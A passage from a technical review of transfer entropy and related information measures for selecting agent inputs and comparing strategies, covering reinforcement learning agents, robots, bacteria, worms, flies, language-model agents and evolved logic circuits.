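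Duplicates can't fully explain why permutation importance failed, because the method also missed the two tosses that had no copies. It used ridge regression, a linear model, to make its predictions. No single toss is correlated with whether all three are equal, so a linear model can't predict this from the tosses, with or without duplicates. A fairer comparison would have used a model that can represent the rule.

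### The Secret Key Game

The next test was a game based on Adi Shamir's method for sharing a secret, in which several people must combine their keys to recover a number. The secret is the height of a quadratic curve at zero, and the three keys are its heights at 1, 2 and 3. It follows that

secret = 3y₁ − 3y₂ + y₃.

The agent sees 25 or 50 whole numbers between 0 and 10 and guesses a secret number. Three of the numbers, in fixed positions, are keys that determine the secret, and the rest are decoys. Keys of 5, 4 and 6, for instance, give a secret of 9. The agent gets one guess per round and loses one point for every unit by which it misses. It learned by an actor-critic method, in which one network chooses actions and another predicts rewards.

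In the 25-number game, TERC kept the three keys and rejected all 22 decoys. UMFI also found all three, and permutation importance found two. Results with 50 numbers were similar. Agents retrained for 20,000 rounds on the three keys earned more than agents that saw every number. During the original training, the keys' scores rose as the agent got better at working out the secret.

For an agent that always guessed correctly, each key would score log₂ 11 = 3.46 bits, since the other two keys leave 11 equally likely answers. The third key gets the same score even though changing it by one moves the secret by only one unit instead of three, because the score measures how well an input narrows down the action, regardless of how far the input moves it. The formula for the secret is linear, which may also be why permutation importance did better here than on the synthetic tables.

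In the preprint, an expert trajectory in this game is one with a score of zero, meaning the guess exactly matches the secret. Analysing only these trajectories would be a mistake, because even a random agent's correct guesses match the secret by definition, so each key would again score 3.46 bits. The rising scores during training are better evidence because they come from whole stretches of training, not just the successes.

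The game also gives an idea of how much computation TERC needs. With 25 numbers, the estimator trained for 2,000 steps on batches of 5,000 examples. With 50 numbers, it trained for 20,000 steps on batches of 10,000. The number of tests doubled, but each network processed 20 times as many examples. Although TERC is linear in the number of tests, the computation each test needs can grow much faster.

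### Cart Pole, Lunar Lander and Pendulum

Westphal and colleagues then used three standard tasks from OpenAI Gym, a collection of small simulated environments. In Cart Pole, the agent pushes a cart left or right to keep a pole upright. In Lunar Lander, it fires engines to land a craft on a target. In Pendulum, it applies a twisting force to swing a pendulum up and hold it upright. They trained the agents for Cart Pole and Lunar Lander with actor-critic learning. For Pendulum, which has continuous actions, they used Proximal Policy Optimization, a method that limits how much each update can change the policy.

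The agents received the original inputs plus random numbers. In Cart Pole, for example, the inputs were the cart's position and velocity, the pole's angle and angular velocity, and three random numbers drawn uniformly between −5 and 5. TERC and UMFI both rejected the random numbers and kept every original input, while permutation importance missed some of the original inputs. Cart Pole agents learned faster without the random numbers.

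TERC found the noise that the experimenters added but removed none of the original inputs, so these results do not show that it can shorten the list of inputs that normally comes with a task. The faster learning reversed the slowdown that the added noise had caused. The noise was also easy to recognise because it consisted of fresh random numbers, much like the column that sets the threshold. An irrelevant temperature reading that drifts slowly, or one that correlates with useful inputs, would be a harder test.

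The 2026 version adds measurements of inference speed, meaning how quickly the trained agent computes its actions:

| Task | Speed-up with the reduced inputs |
|---|---|
| Secret Key Game, 50 numbers | 2.6 times |
| Secret Key Game, 25 numbers | 1.47 times |
| Cart Pole | 1.33 times |
| Lunar Lander | 1.25 times |
| Pendulum | 1.05 times |

The largest gain comes from the game with 47 decoys. Westphal and colleagues specify that the gains come from retraining and running an agent on the reduced inputs. They exclude the time needed for the first round of training and for estimating the scores, so the method saves time overall only if the reduced agent runs or retrains often enough. Speed-ups may also be smaller in deep networks, where the layer that receives the inputs accounts for less of the computation.

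### How much history an agent needs

TERC can also treat past observations as inputs, so it can be used to choose how far back an agent should look. The test was the iterated Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two players repeatedly choose to cooperate or defect. A player scores higher in any one round by defecting, but both players score higher if both cooperate than if both defect. The opponent played Tit-for-N-Tats, defecting only after the agent had defected N times in a row. The best strategy against it is to defect N − 1 times, cooperate once and repeat, which requires remembering the last N − 1 rounds.

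A Q-learning agent saw the last nine rounds, with each round's pair of moves counting as one input. TERC identified the right history length, such as three rounds against Tit-for-4-Tats, but UMFI and permutation importance did not. Training agents with different history lengths confirmed TERC's results. The best play required two rounds of history against Tit-for-3-Tats and all nine against Tit-for-10-Tats, and agents with shorter histories settled on worse strategies.

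This experiment depends on the order of testing more than the preprint suggests. Perfect play against Tit-for-3-Tats repeats the cycle defect, defect, cooperate, so the agent's next move is always the same as its moves three, six and nine rounds ago. Any one of these three inputs is a smaller sufficient set than the last two rounds together.

The preprint says the inputs can be tested "in no particular order", but if the sequential version starts with the most recent round, it removes eight inputs and keeps only the ninth. If it starts with the oldest, it keeps the last two rounds, which is the reported answer. Exploratory moves in the training data would break the exact cycle and might change this result. But an agent retrained on the ninth round alone could not tell whether it had just defected twice. When inputs are past observations, it makes sense to test the oldest first.

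### Scores over the course of training

Westphal and colleagues also calculated the scores separately for each quarter of training, and suggest that this could help interpret an agent. In the first quarter of Cart Pole, the actions depended only on the pole's angular velocity. The agent kept the pole up by moving according to the direction the pole was falling, until the cart reached the edge. In the second quarter, the scores for the cart's position and velocity rose as the agent tried to avoid the edges. The score for position later fell as the cart stayed near the centre. In the best trajectories, the agent made only small corrections, and the pole's angle mattered more.

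The Lunar Lander agent first depended on the craft's angle, then on speed and position, and finally on whether the legs had touched the ground. In Pendulum, all the scores were negligible at first. The pendulum's angular velocity and the height of its tip became important while the agent learned to swing the pendulum up, and the tip's horizontal position became important later, as the agent learned to balance it.

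These accounts are plausible, and an analyst can use the scores to decide which inputs to look at first. But the scores, like transfer entropy, also depend on the situations the agent meets. Once the cart stays near the centre, its position varies less and can explain less of the agent's behaviour, even if the agent would respond to the edge exactly as before. Similarly, an agent that rarely lands almost always gets the same reading from its leg sensors, so their score could rise just because landings become more common.

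An analyst who has saved copies of the agent can separate the two effects by giving every copy the same situations and comparing the scores, since any change must then come from the policy. This also avoids pooling data from a quarter of training, during which the policy changes.

Redundancy also affects the plots. The tip of a pendulum moves in a circle, so its height determines its horizontal position except for whether it is left or right of centre. The score for horizontal position therefore can't exceed 1 bit, however strongly the agent responds to it.

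### What it means to be on the list

Barring estimation errors, an input that passes the test carries information about this agent's actions that the other remaining inputs do not. It may still be irrelevant to the task. Suppose two routes to a goal are equally short, and the agent happens to go left when the wall is red and right when it is blue. The wall's colour would pass the test, although an agent that ignored it would get just as much reward.

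The opposite error, dropping a useful input, is more serious for anyone who plans to retrain. An agent with a poor policy may ignore an input that a better policy would use. If the analyst had stopped the Cart Pole agent after the first quarter of training, TERC would have kept only the angular velocity. A new agent trained on that input alone could not have learned to avoid the edges, because it would not have observed the cart's position. So TERC's usefulness for design depends on whether the first agent learned the task well, which is hardest when there are many irrelevant inputs.

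An input that fails the test may still influence the agent. If two sensors always agree, the sequential version removes whichever it tests first, even if that is the one the agent's network uses. When explaining behaviour, it would help to run the test in several orders and report which inputs always stay, which never stay, and which replace each other. An input that scores above zero against the full set stays in every order, since no other input can replace it.

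The test problems are small for current reinforcement learning. The largest had 50 inputs, 47 of them independent random numbers. A camera image has thousands of pixels, and neighbouring pixels are often nearly interchangeable. Removing any one pixel would barely change the uncertainty about the action, and the pixels kept would depend heavily on the order of testing. TERC is better suited to agents with a few dozen distinct, named inputs.

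### Choosing inputs by the task instead of the policy

In *Sequential knockoffs for variable selection in reinforcement learning*, Ma, Zhu and colleagues (2026) use properties of the environment to define a minimal sufficient state. This is the smallest part of the original state that preserves the reward function and keeps the process a Markov decision process, meaning that the current state and action are enough to predict what comes next. It has to include the inputs that affect the reward, the inputs that affect the future values of those inputs, and so on.

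A knockoff is an artificial copy of an input that preserves its relationships with the other inputs but carries no extra information about the outcome. The analyst keeps an input only if it predicts the outcome clearly better than its knockoff. This test is stricter than TERC's comparison with a single random column, because when an irrelevant input correlates with a useful one, its knockoff also correlates with the useful one.

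Ma and colleagues prove that their algorithm, SEEK, selects the right inputs given enough data. It works with any reinforcement learning method, and in their experiments it selected variables better than several competing methods and led to policies closer to the best possible. TERC also works with any learning method, but the inputs it selects depend on the policy the method produced.

The two criteria can select different inputs even for a perfect agent. Against Tit-for-3-Tats, the best policy needs only the last two rounds, but the opponent's next move, and so the reward, depends on whether the agent defected in all of the last three. A minimal sufficient state therefore includes three rounds. The data can reveal this only if they contain some runs of three defections, which never occur in perfect play. Two rounds are the better choice for explaining what a particular agent responds to,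 but three are safer for designing a new one.

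## Telling strategies apart from recorded behaviour

The Cart Pole agent reacted to the motion of its pole, but each push of the cart also changed what the agent would observe next. A list of the inputs it used leaves out this second effect. Chen and colleagues measure both, calling transfer entropy from observations to actions the reactive flow and transfer entropy from actions to later observations the active flow. The agent that copies fresh coin tosses has no active flow, because its actions don't affect the next toss. A driver who steers at random with closed eyes has an active flow but no reactive flow, because the steering changes the view through the windscreen but the view doesn't affect the steering. An active flow above zero therefore doesn't show skill. Mattingly, Kamino and colleagues (2021) note in *E. coli chemotaxis is information-limited* that even a bacterium that cannot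 navigate has one.

### Flows in three robots

Lungarella and Sporns (2006), in *Mapping Information Flow in Sensorimotor Networks*, measured both flows in three robots. Roboto, a small humanoid, watched a red ball on the end of its own arm. About once a second the arm jumped to a random position, and the head turned to re-centre the ball in the camera's view. Strider walked on four legs around an enclosure containing red and blue blocks. Madame, a simulated robot, drove on two wheels among floating red spheres. Each robot used a saliency map to score the parts of the image by colour, and turned its camera towards the highest score.

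For Roboto, they calculated transfer entropy between the redness of each image point and the size of the head's movement, then repeated this with one series shifted in time. Flow from image to head was highest when the image came one step before the movement, and absent when the image did not come first. Flow from head to image followed the same pattern with the roles reversed. With eight levels per variable and 1,000 steps, estimating probabilities by plain counting could overstate the values by up to about 0.28 bits, but the lack of flow at the wrong shifts suggests the actual error was much smaller.

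Lungarella and Sporns then replayed recorded motor commands, so the head moved as usual but no longer responded to the camera. The flow from image to head almost disappeared. Some flow from head to image remained, because turning the head still shifted the image.

The flow also depended on how often the ball moved. Peak flow from image to head was 0.29 bits when the ball jumped every 5 steps, 0.23 bits when it jumped every 20 steps, and 0.05 bits when it jumped every 100. The robot's controller was the same throughout, so the difference came from the environment.

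Strider learned from a simulated taste sensor that made red blocks rewarding and blue ones unpleasant. After 3,000 steps, the experimenters swapped the two. Before the swap, flow peaked at 0.449 bits from red image points to the head and 0.447 bits from the head to red image points. Afterwards, the robot began to approach blue blocks, flow from red points fell, and flow from blue points rose to a peak of 0.412 bits. Flow from the saliency map to the head stayed high throughout, which suggests that learning changed how colours fed into the map but not how the map controlled the head. These values come from one run, and each is the highest among more than 4,000 image points, so the gap between 0.449 and 0.412 means little.

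In their experiments with the robot Madame, Lungarella and Sporns varied the body instead, changing how tightly the light sensors of its simulated retina clustered around the centre. Information flow from wheels to image exceeded flow from image to wheels at every setting. Both flows were larger when the sensors were tightly clustered than when they were more evenly spread, although the robot behaved in much the same way. A difference in bits between two robots with different cameras is therefore not enough to show that their strategies differ.

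### A model of running and tumbling

The robot study measured flows without asking how they relate to success. Chen and colleagues answer this exactly for their simplified bacterium, which runs or tumbles while facing up or down a gradient. It moves between these four states at constant rates:

| Change | Rate |
|---|---|
| Run to tumble, facing up | γ_up |
| Run to tumble, facing down | γ_down |
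| Tumble to run | 1 |
| Direction reverses during a tumble | λ |
| Direction reverses during a run | αλ |

The bacterium climbs if γ_up is lower than γ_down, since its runs then last longer in the right direction. The factor α lies between 0 and 1, and a low value means that runs hold their direction for a long time. The measure of success is the chemotaxis index, Δ, the fraction of time the bacterium spends running up minus the fraction it spends running down. Setting γ_down = K and γ_up = 1/K gives

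Δ = (K − 1) / [(K + 1)(2αλ + α + 1)].

The reactive flow is positive when the tumbling rate depends on direction. The active flow is positive when direction reverses at different rates in runs and tumbles. With λ = 1, and flows in bits per unit of time, the model's formulas give:

| K | α | Reactive flow | Active flow | Geometric mean | Chemotaxis index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.1 | 0.158 | 0.292 | 0.215 | 0.256 |
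| 2.9 | 0.3 | 0.372 | 0.128 | 0.219 | 0.256 |
| 5 | 0.1 | 0.625 | 0.238 | 0.386 | 0.513 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.165 | 0 | 0 | 0.083 |

The bacteria in the first and last rows have almost the same reactive flow, but those in the first row climb three times as fast. In the last row, a run loses its direction as quickly as a tumble does, so a good decision soon stops helping the bacterium climb. The first two rows have opposite mixes of the two flows, but the same index and nearly the same geometric mean (the square root of the product of the flows).

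The geometric mean appears because of how the flows and the index grow from zero. Let x be the difference between the two tumbling rates, and y the difference between the two reversal rates. Each flow is zero when its difference is zero and can never be negative, so while the differences are small, the reactive flow grows as x² and the active flow as y². The index starts with a term in x itself, because reversing the sign of x turns a climber into a descender. It also has a term in xy, because a correct response is worth more when direction lasts. As x is proportional to the square root of the reactive flow, and y to that of the active flow, xy is proportional to their geometric mean. The full predictor is

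Φ = A√T_reactive + B√(T_reactive × T_active) − C T_reactive,

where A, B and C are positive and depend on the other rates. B is usually the largest. Without reactive flow every term vanishes and navigation is impossible, but without active flow the first term survives, as in the last row of the table.

Chen and colleagues compared several predictors across the model's parameter settings. R² is the share of the variation in the index that each one explains:

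| Predictor | R² |
|---|---|
| Full predictor, Φ | 0.95 |
| Geometric mean of the two flows | 0.9 |
| Mutual information between direction and action | 0.8 |
| Square root of reactive flow | 0.4 |
| Entropy production, a measure of energy dissipated | 0.2 |

Mutual information predicts success nearly as well as the geometric mean and is easier to estimate, so the two flows add only a little when the goal is just to predict success. However, they also distinguish agents that succeed in different ways, which a single number can't do.

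### Bacteria, worms and flies

Real tracks contain continuous speeds and concentrations, so Chen and colleagues reduced them to two series of two states each. The sensory series records whether the animal is moving up or down the gradient for bacteria and worms, and whether odour is present for flies. For the action series, they took the forward and turning speeds over short windows, about two seconds for bacteria, and used a clustering algorithm to sort the windows into two classes. They chose the window length that made behaviour most predictable. The classes matched known behaviours, which were running and tumbling in the bacterium *E. coli*, steering and sharp turns in the worm *C. elegans*, and walking and stopping in fruit flies.

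A single track contains few switches between states. The researchers therefore ranked the tracks by the share of time spent in one state, such as tumbling, and pooled neighbouring tracks in groups of 20 to 50. They corrected each group's estimated flows for limited data. Reducing behaviour to two states probably makes the estimates too low, while conditioning on only one past step tends to make them too high.

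The next comparison is between the full predictor and one that contains only the square root of the reactive flow:

| Data | Number of groups | Reduction in prediction error |
|---|---|---|
| Four-state model | 16,000 | 75.1% |
| Biophysical model of bacteria | 200 | 52.9% |
| Reinforcement learning agent | 461 | 17.8% |
| Bacteria | 70 | 12.1% |
| Worms | 121 | 10.5% |
| Flies | 104 | 8.7% |

A statistical criterion that penalises extra terms favoured the full predictor in all six cases. But the improvement shrinks from 75% in the model that suggested the formula to about 10% in animals, so the active flow adds only modest predictive power for animals. The result for bacteria may also be partly due to the grouping, because the groups differ in how much the bacteria tumble, and biologists already knew that bacteria that tumble more climb more slowly.

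The bacteria were recorded for a total of more than 5,000 hours as they swam in a gradient of methyl-aspartate, an attractant. Their flows were around 0.01 bits per second, about the same as earlier measurements inside the cells' signalling pathway. Some groups performed almost equally well with different mixes of active and reactive flow. In one pair, the average speeds up the gradient were 0.40 and 0.45 micrometres per second. The group with more active flow tumbled less and made runs that were better aligned with the gradient, while the group with more reactive flow corrected its direction more often by tumbling. The cells were genetically identical, so genes do not explain the difference.

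The main result for worms, which crawled across a plate with an odour peak, is the 10.5% reduction in error. For flies, which walked upwind through a patchy plume of smoke, Chen and colleagues mapped both flows across the arena and found differences that an average over the whole arena would have hidden. Reactive flow was strongest far downwind, where encounters with odour were irregular and hard to predict. Active flow was concentrated upwind near the plume's edges, which the flies kept crossing as they turned back towards the centre. In a steady ribbon of smoke, reactive flow was also higher downwind, though less so. This suggests that the downwind pattern comes partly from how flies begin the task and only partly from the patchiness of the plume.

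### A learner choosing between two arms

The reinforcement learning agent in the comparison of predictors moves along a line, gaining a point for each step up a gradient and losing one for each step down. Its policy has two adjustable numbers. Chen and colleagues also study a learner that faces a two-armed bandit, a standard problem of choosing repeatedly between two options with uncertain rewards. Each state combines an arm (left or right) with a reward (positive or negative), so there are again four. The learner stores a value for each state, which it updates by Q-learning, and these values set how readily it switches arms.

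A parameter called inverse temperature controls how strictly the learner follows its values. When it is low, choices are nearly random and reactive flow is small, but active flow is large because the reward still depends on the arm. As inverse temperature rises, choices become more deterministic, the learner earns more, reactive flow rises and active flow gradually falls. A plausible reason for the fall is that a strict learner's choice follows from the reward it has just received, so it adds less to a forecast of the next reward.

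The geometric mean rises with reward only while inverse temperature is low. Chen and colleagues found a similar limit in the four-state model when they held reactive flow at 0.01 bits and chose the best tumbling rates for each level of active flow. An intermediate active flow was best when runs held their direction for a long time, but more active flow was always better when direction was short-lived. They derived Φ in the short-lived case.

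During learning, both flows settled at the same pace as the reward, so in principle they could be used to follow an agent's training. The two flows moved in opposite directions as this learner's policy improved. But the learner has only four stored values, two actions and no sensors apart from its reward, so a network with dozens of inputs may behave differently.

### When feedback is too strong

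Das and ten Wolde (2026), in *Navigation driven by bidirectional information transmission between sensing and actuation*, independently studied the same loop in models where position, velocity and sensing vary continuously. They define the flows differently, with feedforward information running from the outside signal to the cell's internal reading of it, and feedback information running from that reading, through the cell's movement, to the future signal. They multiply each flow by the time over which its source signal stays correlated, which gives an amount in nats rather than a rate.

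One model describes a larger cell that compares concentrations at its front and back and tries to stay near a peak. Performance is the inverse of the variance of its position, relative to a fixed reference. In shallow gradients,

performance = 2 T_FF / (r + 1/r), with r = √[(2 T_FB + 1)² − 1],

where T_FF is the feedforward and T_FB the feedback information. More feedforward information always helps. Feedback information is best at (√2 − 1)/2, or about 0.21 nats. At 0.05 nats the cell achieves 76% of the best performance possible with the same feedforward information, and at 1 nat only 63%. The reason is noise in the internal reading. A cell that responds weakly wastes what it has sensed, and one that responds too strongly chases its own sensing errors. An observer would record plenty of information flowing both ways around a cell that navigates badly.

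The other model describes a small cell, such as a bacterium, that senses changes over time as it swims. Here performance in shallow gradients with a weak response is

4 [ρ/(1 + ρ)] √(T_FF × T_FB),

where ρ is the speed of sensing relative to the speed at which velocity changes. This contains the same geometric mean that Chen and colleagues found. In a detailed simulation of *E. coli*, the formula predicted the climbing speed without any fitted parameters. When Das and ten Wolde made the simulated cells respond more strongly, performance peaked at a feedback information of about 4 nats and then fell. That is nearly 20 times the optimum in the first model, so there is no universal value above which feedback becomes excessive.

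The two groups agree that performance depends on both flows, that it follows their geometric mean in weakly responding bacteria, and that maximising the flow from behaviour back to the senses can be a mistake. They disagree on whether a cell can navigate without that flow. It can in the four-state model, as in the last row of the table, where the bacterium just runs for longer when it faces up, but it can't according to Das and ten Wolde. Much of this disagreement is about definitions. In their simulation of *E. coli*, the signal includes whether the cell is running, so a cell that ran for longer when facing up would already have feedback information.

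They also disagree about how much of the past to include. Chen and colleagues use one past step, and their check on the four-state model supports this when responses are weak and directions short-lived. In the continuous model of the larger cell, however, one-step values can be far from the full-history ones, and no formula that uses only one-step values gives the performance. The check is therefore weak support for using one-step values on continuous recordings. But Chen and colleagues' flows need only tracks, while the feedforward and feedback information also require a record of the cell's internal state. Das and ten Wolde have so far tested their formulas only in simulation.

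### Language-model agents

Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents*, apply a measure of the active kind to language models that act over many turns. They measure how much the agent's action reveals about the state a random number of steps later, given the current state. They average this over the agent's own behaviour and call it effective empowerment.

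Counting works poorly on text because two differently worded descriptions of the same position count as different states. EELMA instead turns observations and actions into numerical vectors and trains networks to match current observations with later ones. One score uses the current observation alone, and another also uses the action. The average difference between the scores estimates how much information the action adds about the later observation.

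EELMA's estimates of empowerment had a rank correlation of between 0.80 and 0.94 with directly calculated values in two games: a 5-by-5 grid with boxes, played by GPT-4o-mini, and the Tower of Hanoi, played by Claude 3.5 Sonnet. In the grid, empowerment was very low when fixed boxes confined the agent to two squares, higher when it had a way out, and highest when it could push the boxes. Across these games and more realistic web-browsing and tool-use tasks, agents with higher empowerment tended to earn more reward.

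Song and colleagues suggest using empowerment to assess agents when no one has defined a task. The theoretical argument for this assumes that rewards are spread evenly over the possible states. Empowerment may be misleading for an agent with one fixed goal, because the bandit learner's active flow fell as its reward rose. It also measures only how actions affect later observations, not the reverse. An agent that clicked at random on a web page could have considerable influence over what it saw next without reading any of it.

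### Judging whether a flow is large

A flow of 0.01 bits per second is normal for a bacterium but would be negligible for Roboto. To interpret a value, the analyst needs to know how large or small it could have been.

Measured over the full history, the flows in the two directions add up to the total mutual information between observations and actions, which can't exceed the entropy of the actions. For an agent with two possible actions, the two flows together are therefore at most 1 bit per step. If the agent's observations determine nearly every action, there is little room left for flow from its actions to its observations. Abel and colleagues prove that an agent's capacity to be influenced and its capacity to influence can conflict. *A Bellman Optimality Equation for Plasticity* describes the first capacity as a maximum over possible environments and the second as a maximum over possible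 agents, so the flows measured in a single recording are normally below these maxima.

Physics can set a tighter limit. A bacterium learns about its surroundings only from molecules that reach its surface, at random moments. The transfer entropy from the signal to these arrivals is an upper limit for every later stage. *Chemotaxing E. coli do not count single molecules* (2024) compares this limit with the transfer entropy from the signal to the cell's internal activity, and concludes that the arrivals are not what limits the cells.

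A lower limit is often more useful: the least flow with which any policy could do the task equally well. Tanaka and colleagues define a transfer-entropy-regularised decision process, in which the aim is to minimise

expected cost + β × transfer entropy from states to actions.

The best policy minimises a measure of poor performance, such as time taken or errors made, plus β times the information flow. At β = 0 this is an ordinary control problem. As β rises, the best policy depends less on the state. Solving the problem for many values of β gives a curve of the least flow needed for each level of performance.

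Suppose that the copying agent's signals are independent coin tosses and each mismatch has a penalty of 1. On such a curve, the least information that allows its 10% error rate is 0.531 bits, which is exactly what the agent uses. It would be the best possible agent if each bit had a penalty of 0.315. Suppose another agent has the same error rate but has two buttons for each answer, and picks between them according to a wall colour that changes at random. Its flow is 1.531 bits, and the extra bit does not reduce its errors. Flow well above the minimum thus suggests that an agent is responding to something irrelevant to its task, or responding inefficiently to something relevant. A value below the minimum points to an error in the estimate or the wrong choice of penalty.

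Mattingly and colleagues derive a curve of this type for bacteria, which gives the highest possible climbing speed at each information rate. They point out that any response to the signal transfers information but doesn't necessarily produce much speed.

To find the curve, Tanaka and colleagues alternate between two calculations. They work forward in time to calculate how often each state occurs and how often the current policy takes each action on average. They then work backward from the end to revise the policy, raising the probability of actions that are common on average or lead to low future cost. Repeating these steps converges on a solution, but it may be only a local minimum. Even a problem with two states, two actions and two time steps can have two local minima. The computed curve may therefore lie above the true one, which could explain why an agent falls slightly below it.

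The main example is a maze, in which a guide who knows the layout gives directions to a walker who doesn't. An instruction works 80% of the time when the way is clear. One route is short but passes several dead ends, so the guide needs to know exactly where the walker is. The other is longer but requires less precision. When the penalty on using information is small (β = 1), the best policy found takes the short route. If only the penalty is raised (to β = 10), the best policy found takes the long route and the information flow is lower.

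With the high penalty on transfer entropy, cutting the time allowed from 55 steps to 45 also produced a qualitatively different solution. Treating the guide's last instruction as known when calculating the transfer entropy brought back the short route. The minimum is therefore valid only for a particular deadline and a particular choice of known past actions, and the analyst has to calculate the measured flow with the same deadline and known actions.

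Tanaka and colleagues also prove that if an agent's sensors send data over a communication link to a controller elsewhere, no coding scheme can reach the same performance while sending fewer bits than the minimum transfer entropy.

Calculating the curve requires the environment's transition probabilities and a manageable number of states. The amount of computation grows with the square of the number of states and exponentially with the number of past actions taken as known. The calculation is feasible for a small simulated task, but not for a fly in a smoke plume. When the curve can't be calculated, the best available comparison is often with another animal or agent that does the same task equally well, as with the two groups of bacteria.

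## Checking whether an input really causes the actions

A large flow from an input does not establish that the agent acted because of that input. Before saying so, an analyst should make four checks:

1. The agent can receive the input, or something that the input affects.
2. The input varied enough in the record for a response to show.
3. Its score stays above chance when the analyst takes the agent's other inputs as known.
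4. Changing the input alone, with everything else the agent receives held fixed, changes the probabilities of its actions.

The fourth check gives the strongest evidence, but the analyst must be able to rerun the agent. An input can fail the third check merely because another input duplicates it, and an input that never varied may still affect the actions.

### A lamp that the agent cannot see

Suppose the copying agent's signals are independent coin tosses, and a lamp the agent cannot see matches the signal 95% of the time. The action matches the lamp when both agree with the signal (0.95 × 0.9) or both disagree with it (0.05 × 0.1), which happens 86% of the time. The transfer entropy from the lamp to the action is therefore 0.416 bits, more than three quarters of the 0.531 bits from the signal itself.

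A significance test would not catch this problem. In a record of 1,000 steps, the transfer entropy from an unrelated lamp would exceed about 0.004 bits only 5% of the time, so this lamp passes easily. The lamp and the actions really are statistically dependent, but the signal causes that dependence.

If the analyst recorded the signal and takes it as known, the lamp's transfer entropy falls to zero, as the dial's did. Without a record of the signal, no calculation can remove the 0.416 bits, because an agent that watched the lamp and copied it 86% of the time would leave the same record of lamp and action. *Building causation links in stochastic nonlinear systems from data* (2025) warns against reading transfer entropy as a direct description of a physical mechanism, because the results cannot reflect causes that the analyst left out.

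An experiment can show whether an input causes the actions. Tian, Hou and colleagues (2022) explain in *A unified theory of information transfer and causal relation* that when two variables share a cause, observing one changes the odds of the other, but setting one does not. If an experimenter switches the lamp by tossing a separate coin, the action matches the lamp only half the time, and the transfer entropy is zero.

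### A stop sensor that rarely fires

The opposite error is to dismiss an input because its score is low, even though the agent always obeys it. Suppose a stop sensor fires at random on one step in 1,000 and always halts the agent. Its score cannot exceed the sensor's own entropy, which is 0.011 bits, and reaches that limit only if the agent never halts for any other reason. If the agent also halts on 10% of the other steps, the score drops to 0.003 bits.

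A record of 1,000 steps has a 37% chance of containing no firing. The transfer entropy calculated from it is then exactly zero, even though the policy always responds to the sensor. Better estimators can't help, because the record contains no example of the response.

If the sensor did fire, local transfer entropy is more revealing than the average. For an agent that never halts otherwise, the local value on the step where the sensor fires is almost 10 bits. An analyst who sorted the steps by local value would find that step at once, but would probably discard the sensor if they ranked inputs by their averages.

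### Errors in circuits with known wiring

Both examples are artificial and don't show how often such errors occur. *Can Transfer Entropy Infer Information Flow in Neuronal Circuits for Cognitive Processing?* (Tehrani-Saleh and Adami, 2020) tested transfer entropy on small digital brains whose wiring could be inspected. Each brain had 16 on-off neurons, including its sensors and outputs, connected by two-input logic gates. An evolutionary algorithm bred 100 populations for each of two tasks over 10,000 generations.

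In the motion detection task, a brain received input from two neighbouring points at two successive moments and had to report movement in one direction, movement in the other, or neither. In the sound localisation task, it received sounds at two ears with different delays and had to identify which of five angles they came from. Tehrani-Saleh and Adami analysed the best brain from each population that solved its task perfectly.

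They recorded every neuron while the brain performed every possible trial, then calculated transfer entropy for each pair of neurons with one step of history. They counted any value above zero as a detected link. For comparison, they built a map of true influence from the gates and the logic table of the whole brain, leaving out connections that made no difference to the receiving neuron.

| | Motion detection | Sound localisation |
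|---|---|---|
| Brains analysed | 98 | 71 |
| Snapshots recorded per brain | 64 | 20 |
| Share of true links detected | 73.1% | 78.7% |
| Share of unlinked pairs wrongly flagged | 7.7% | 18.5% |
| True links detected per brain | 6.8 | 10.1 |
| False links per brain | 19.0 | 45.1 |

Comparing the last two rows shows that most reported links can be false even when the false-alarm rate is seemingly tolerable. With 16 neurons there are 256 ordered pairs, counting each neuron paired with itself, but only about 9 are truly linked in a motion detector and 13 in a sound localiser. With so many unlinked pairs, even a low error rate produces more false links than true ones. Only about a quarter of the links that transfer entropy reported in motion detection were real, and less than a fifth in sound localisation.

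The tasks differed partly because evolution built their circuits from different gates. Pairwise transfer entropy misses the whole bit of an exclusive-or gate's output, and 0.19 of the 0.81 bits in the output of gates such as AND. Tehrani-Saleh and Adami removed gates one at a time to find the ones each brain needed. For those gates, they estimated that transfer entropy would misjudge 0.25 bits per gate in motion detection and 0.34 in sound localisation. These estimates assume that each gate's inputs are independent and equally often 0 and 1, which is not generally true in a working brain.

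The high false-alarm rate in sound localisation more likely comes from its small set of situations than from hidden information. Hidden information explains missed links, and sound localisation had a lower share of those than motion detection. There were only five possible trials in sound localisation and 16 in motion detection, each lasting four snapshots. Over so few steps, neurons that fire in regular patterns easily coincide by chance, and some of the inferred links ran backwards, from effect to cause. Recording for longer would not have helped, because the brains were deterministic and would have repeated the same activity.

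A higher threshold would remove some false links, but also some true ones. Conditioning on other neurons might reduce both kinds of error, but would need more varied data. But the recordings had no noise and included every neuron, unlike recordings from animals. The results are a strong reason not to treat a diagram of pairwise transfer entropies as a wiring diagram.

### Information transfer and causal effect

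*Differentiating information transfer and causal effect* (Lizier and Prokopenko, 2008) separates two questions that researchers often confuse. Transfer entropy measures how much knowing the source helps to predict the target. Finding out how much changing the source would alter the target generally requires an intervention.

They compared transfer entropy with the causal measure in a cellular automaton, where the rule gives the true causes. Much of the row settles into a repeating background pattern. Each cell's past predicts its next state there, so transfer entropy almost vanishes, even though changing a neighbouring cell would still change the outcome. The causal measure was about as high in this background as in the gliders that moved across it, whereas transfer entropy was much higher in the gliders. Both results are correct, because the two measures quantify different things. Similarly,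 when an agent copies a blinking lamp, its past actions predict its next one, so transfer entropy from the lamp almost vanishes even though the lamp causes the actions.

Much of the difference between the causal measure and transfer entropy comes from how much of the target's history is conditioned on. For influence from one neighbour, the causal measure averaged 0.523 bits. Transfer entropy, conditioned on the other neighbour, was 0.193 bits with 16 past states of the target also conditioned on, and 0.521 bits with only one. Of these past states, only the most recent directly causes the target's next state in this automaton.

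Lizier and Prokopenko therefore advise using interventions first. If that is impossible, an analyst can sometimes calculate the effect of an intervention from observations by averaging the response over the natural distribution of the variables that could have produced a false link. This works only if all the relevant combinations of values occur in the record. Failing that, they recommend transfer entropy conditioned on the target's other direct causes. These include the target's own past values that are direct causes, "no more, no less".

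For a memoryless agent, past actions are not direct causes of the next one, so this advice leads to TERC's leave-one-out score rather than transfer entropy. But the advice assumes that the analyst knows which other causes to include, and this is often what the analyst is trying to find out.

Even the recommended substitute can fail when the data lack a crucial combination of conditions. Lizier and Prokopenko give the example of a short circuit that starts a fire only if flammable material is nearby. Transfer entropy cannot reveal this link unless the data include a short circuit near flammable material with no other possible cause of fire. The stop sensor that never fired is a simpler case of the same problem.

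### Interventional information flow

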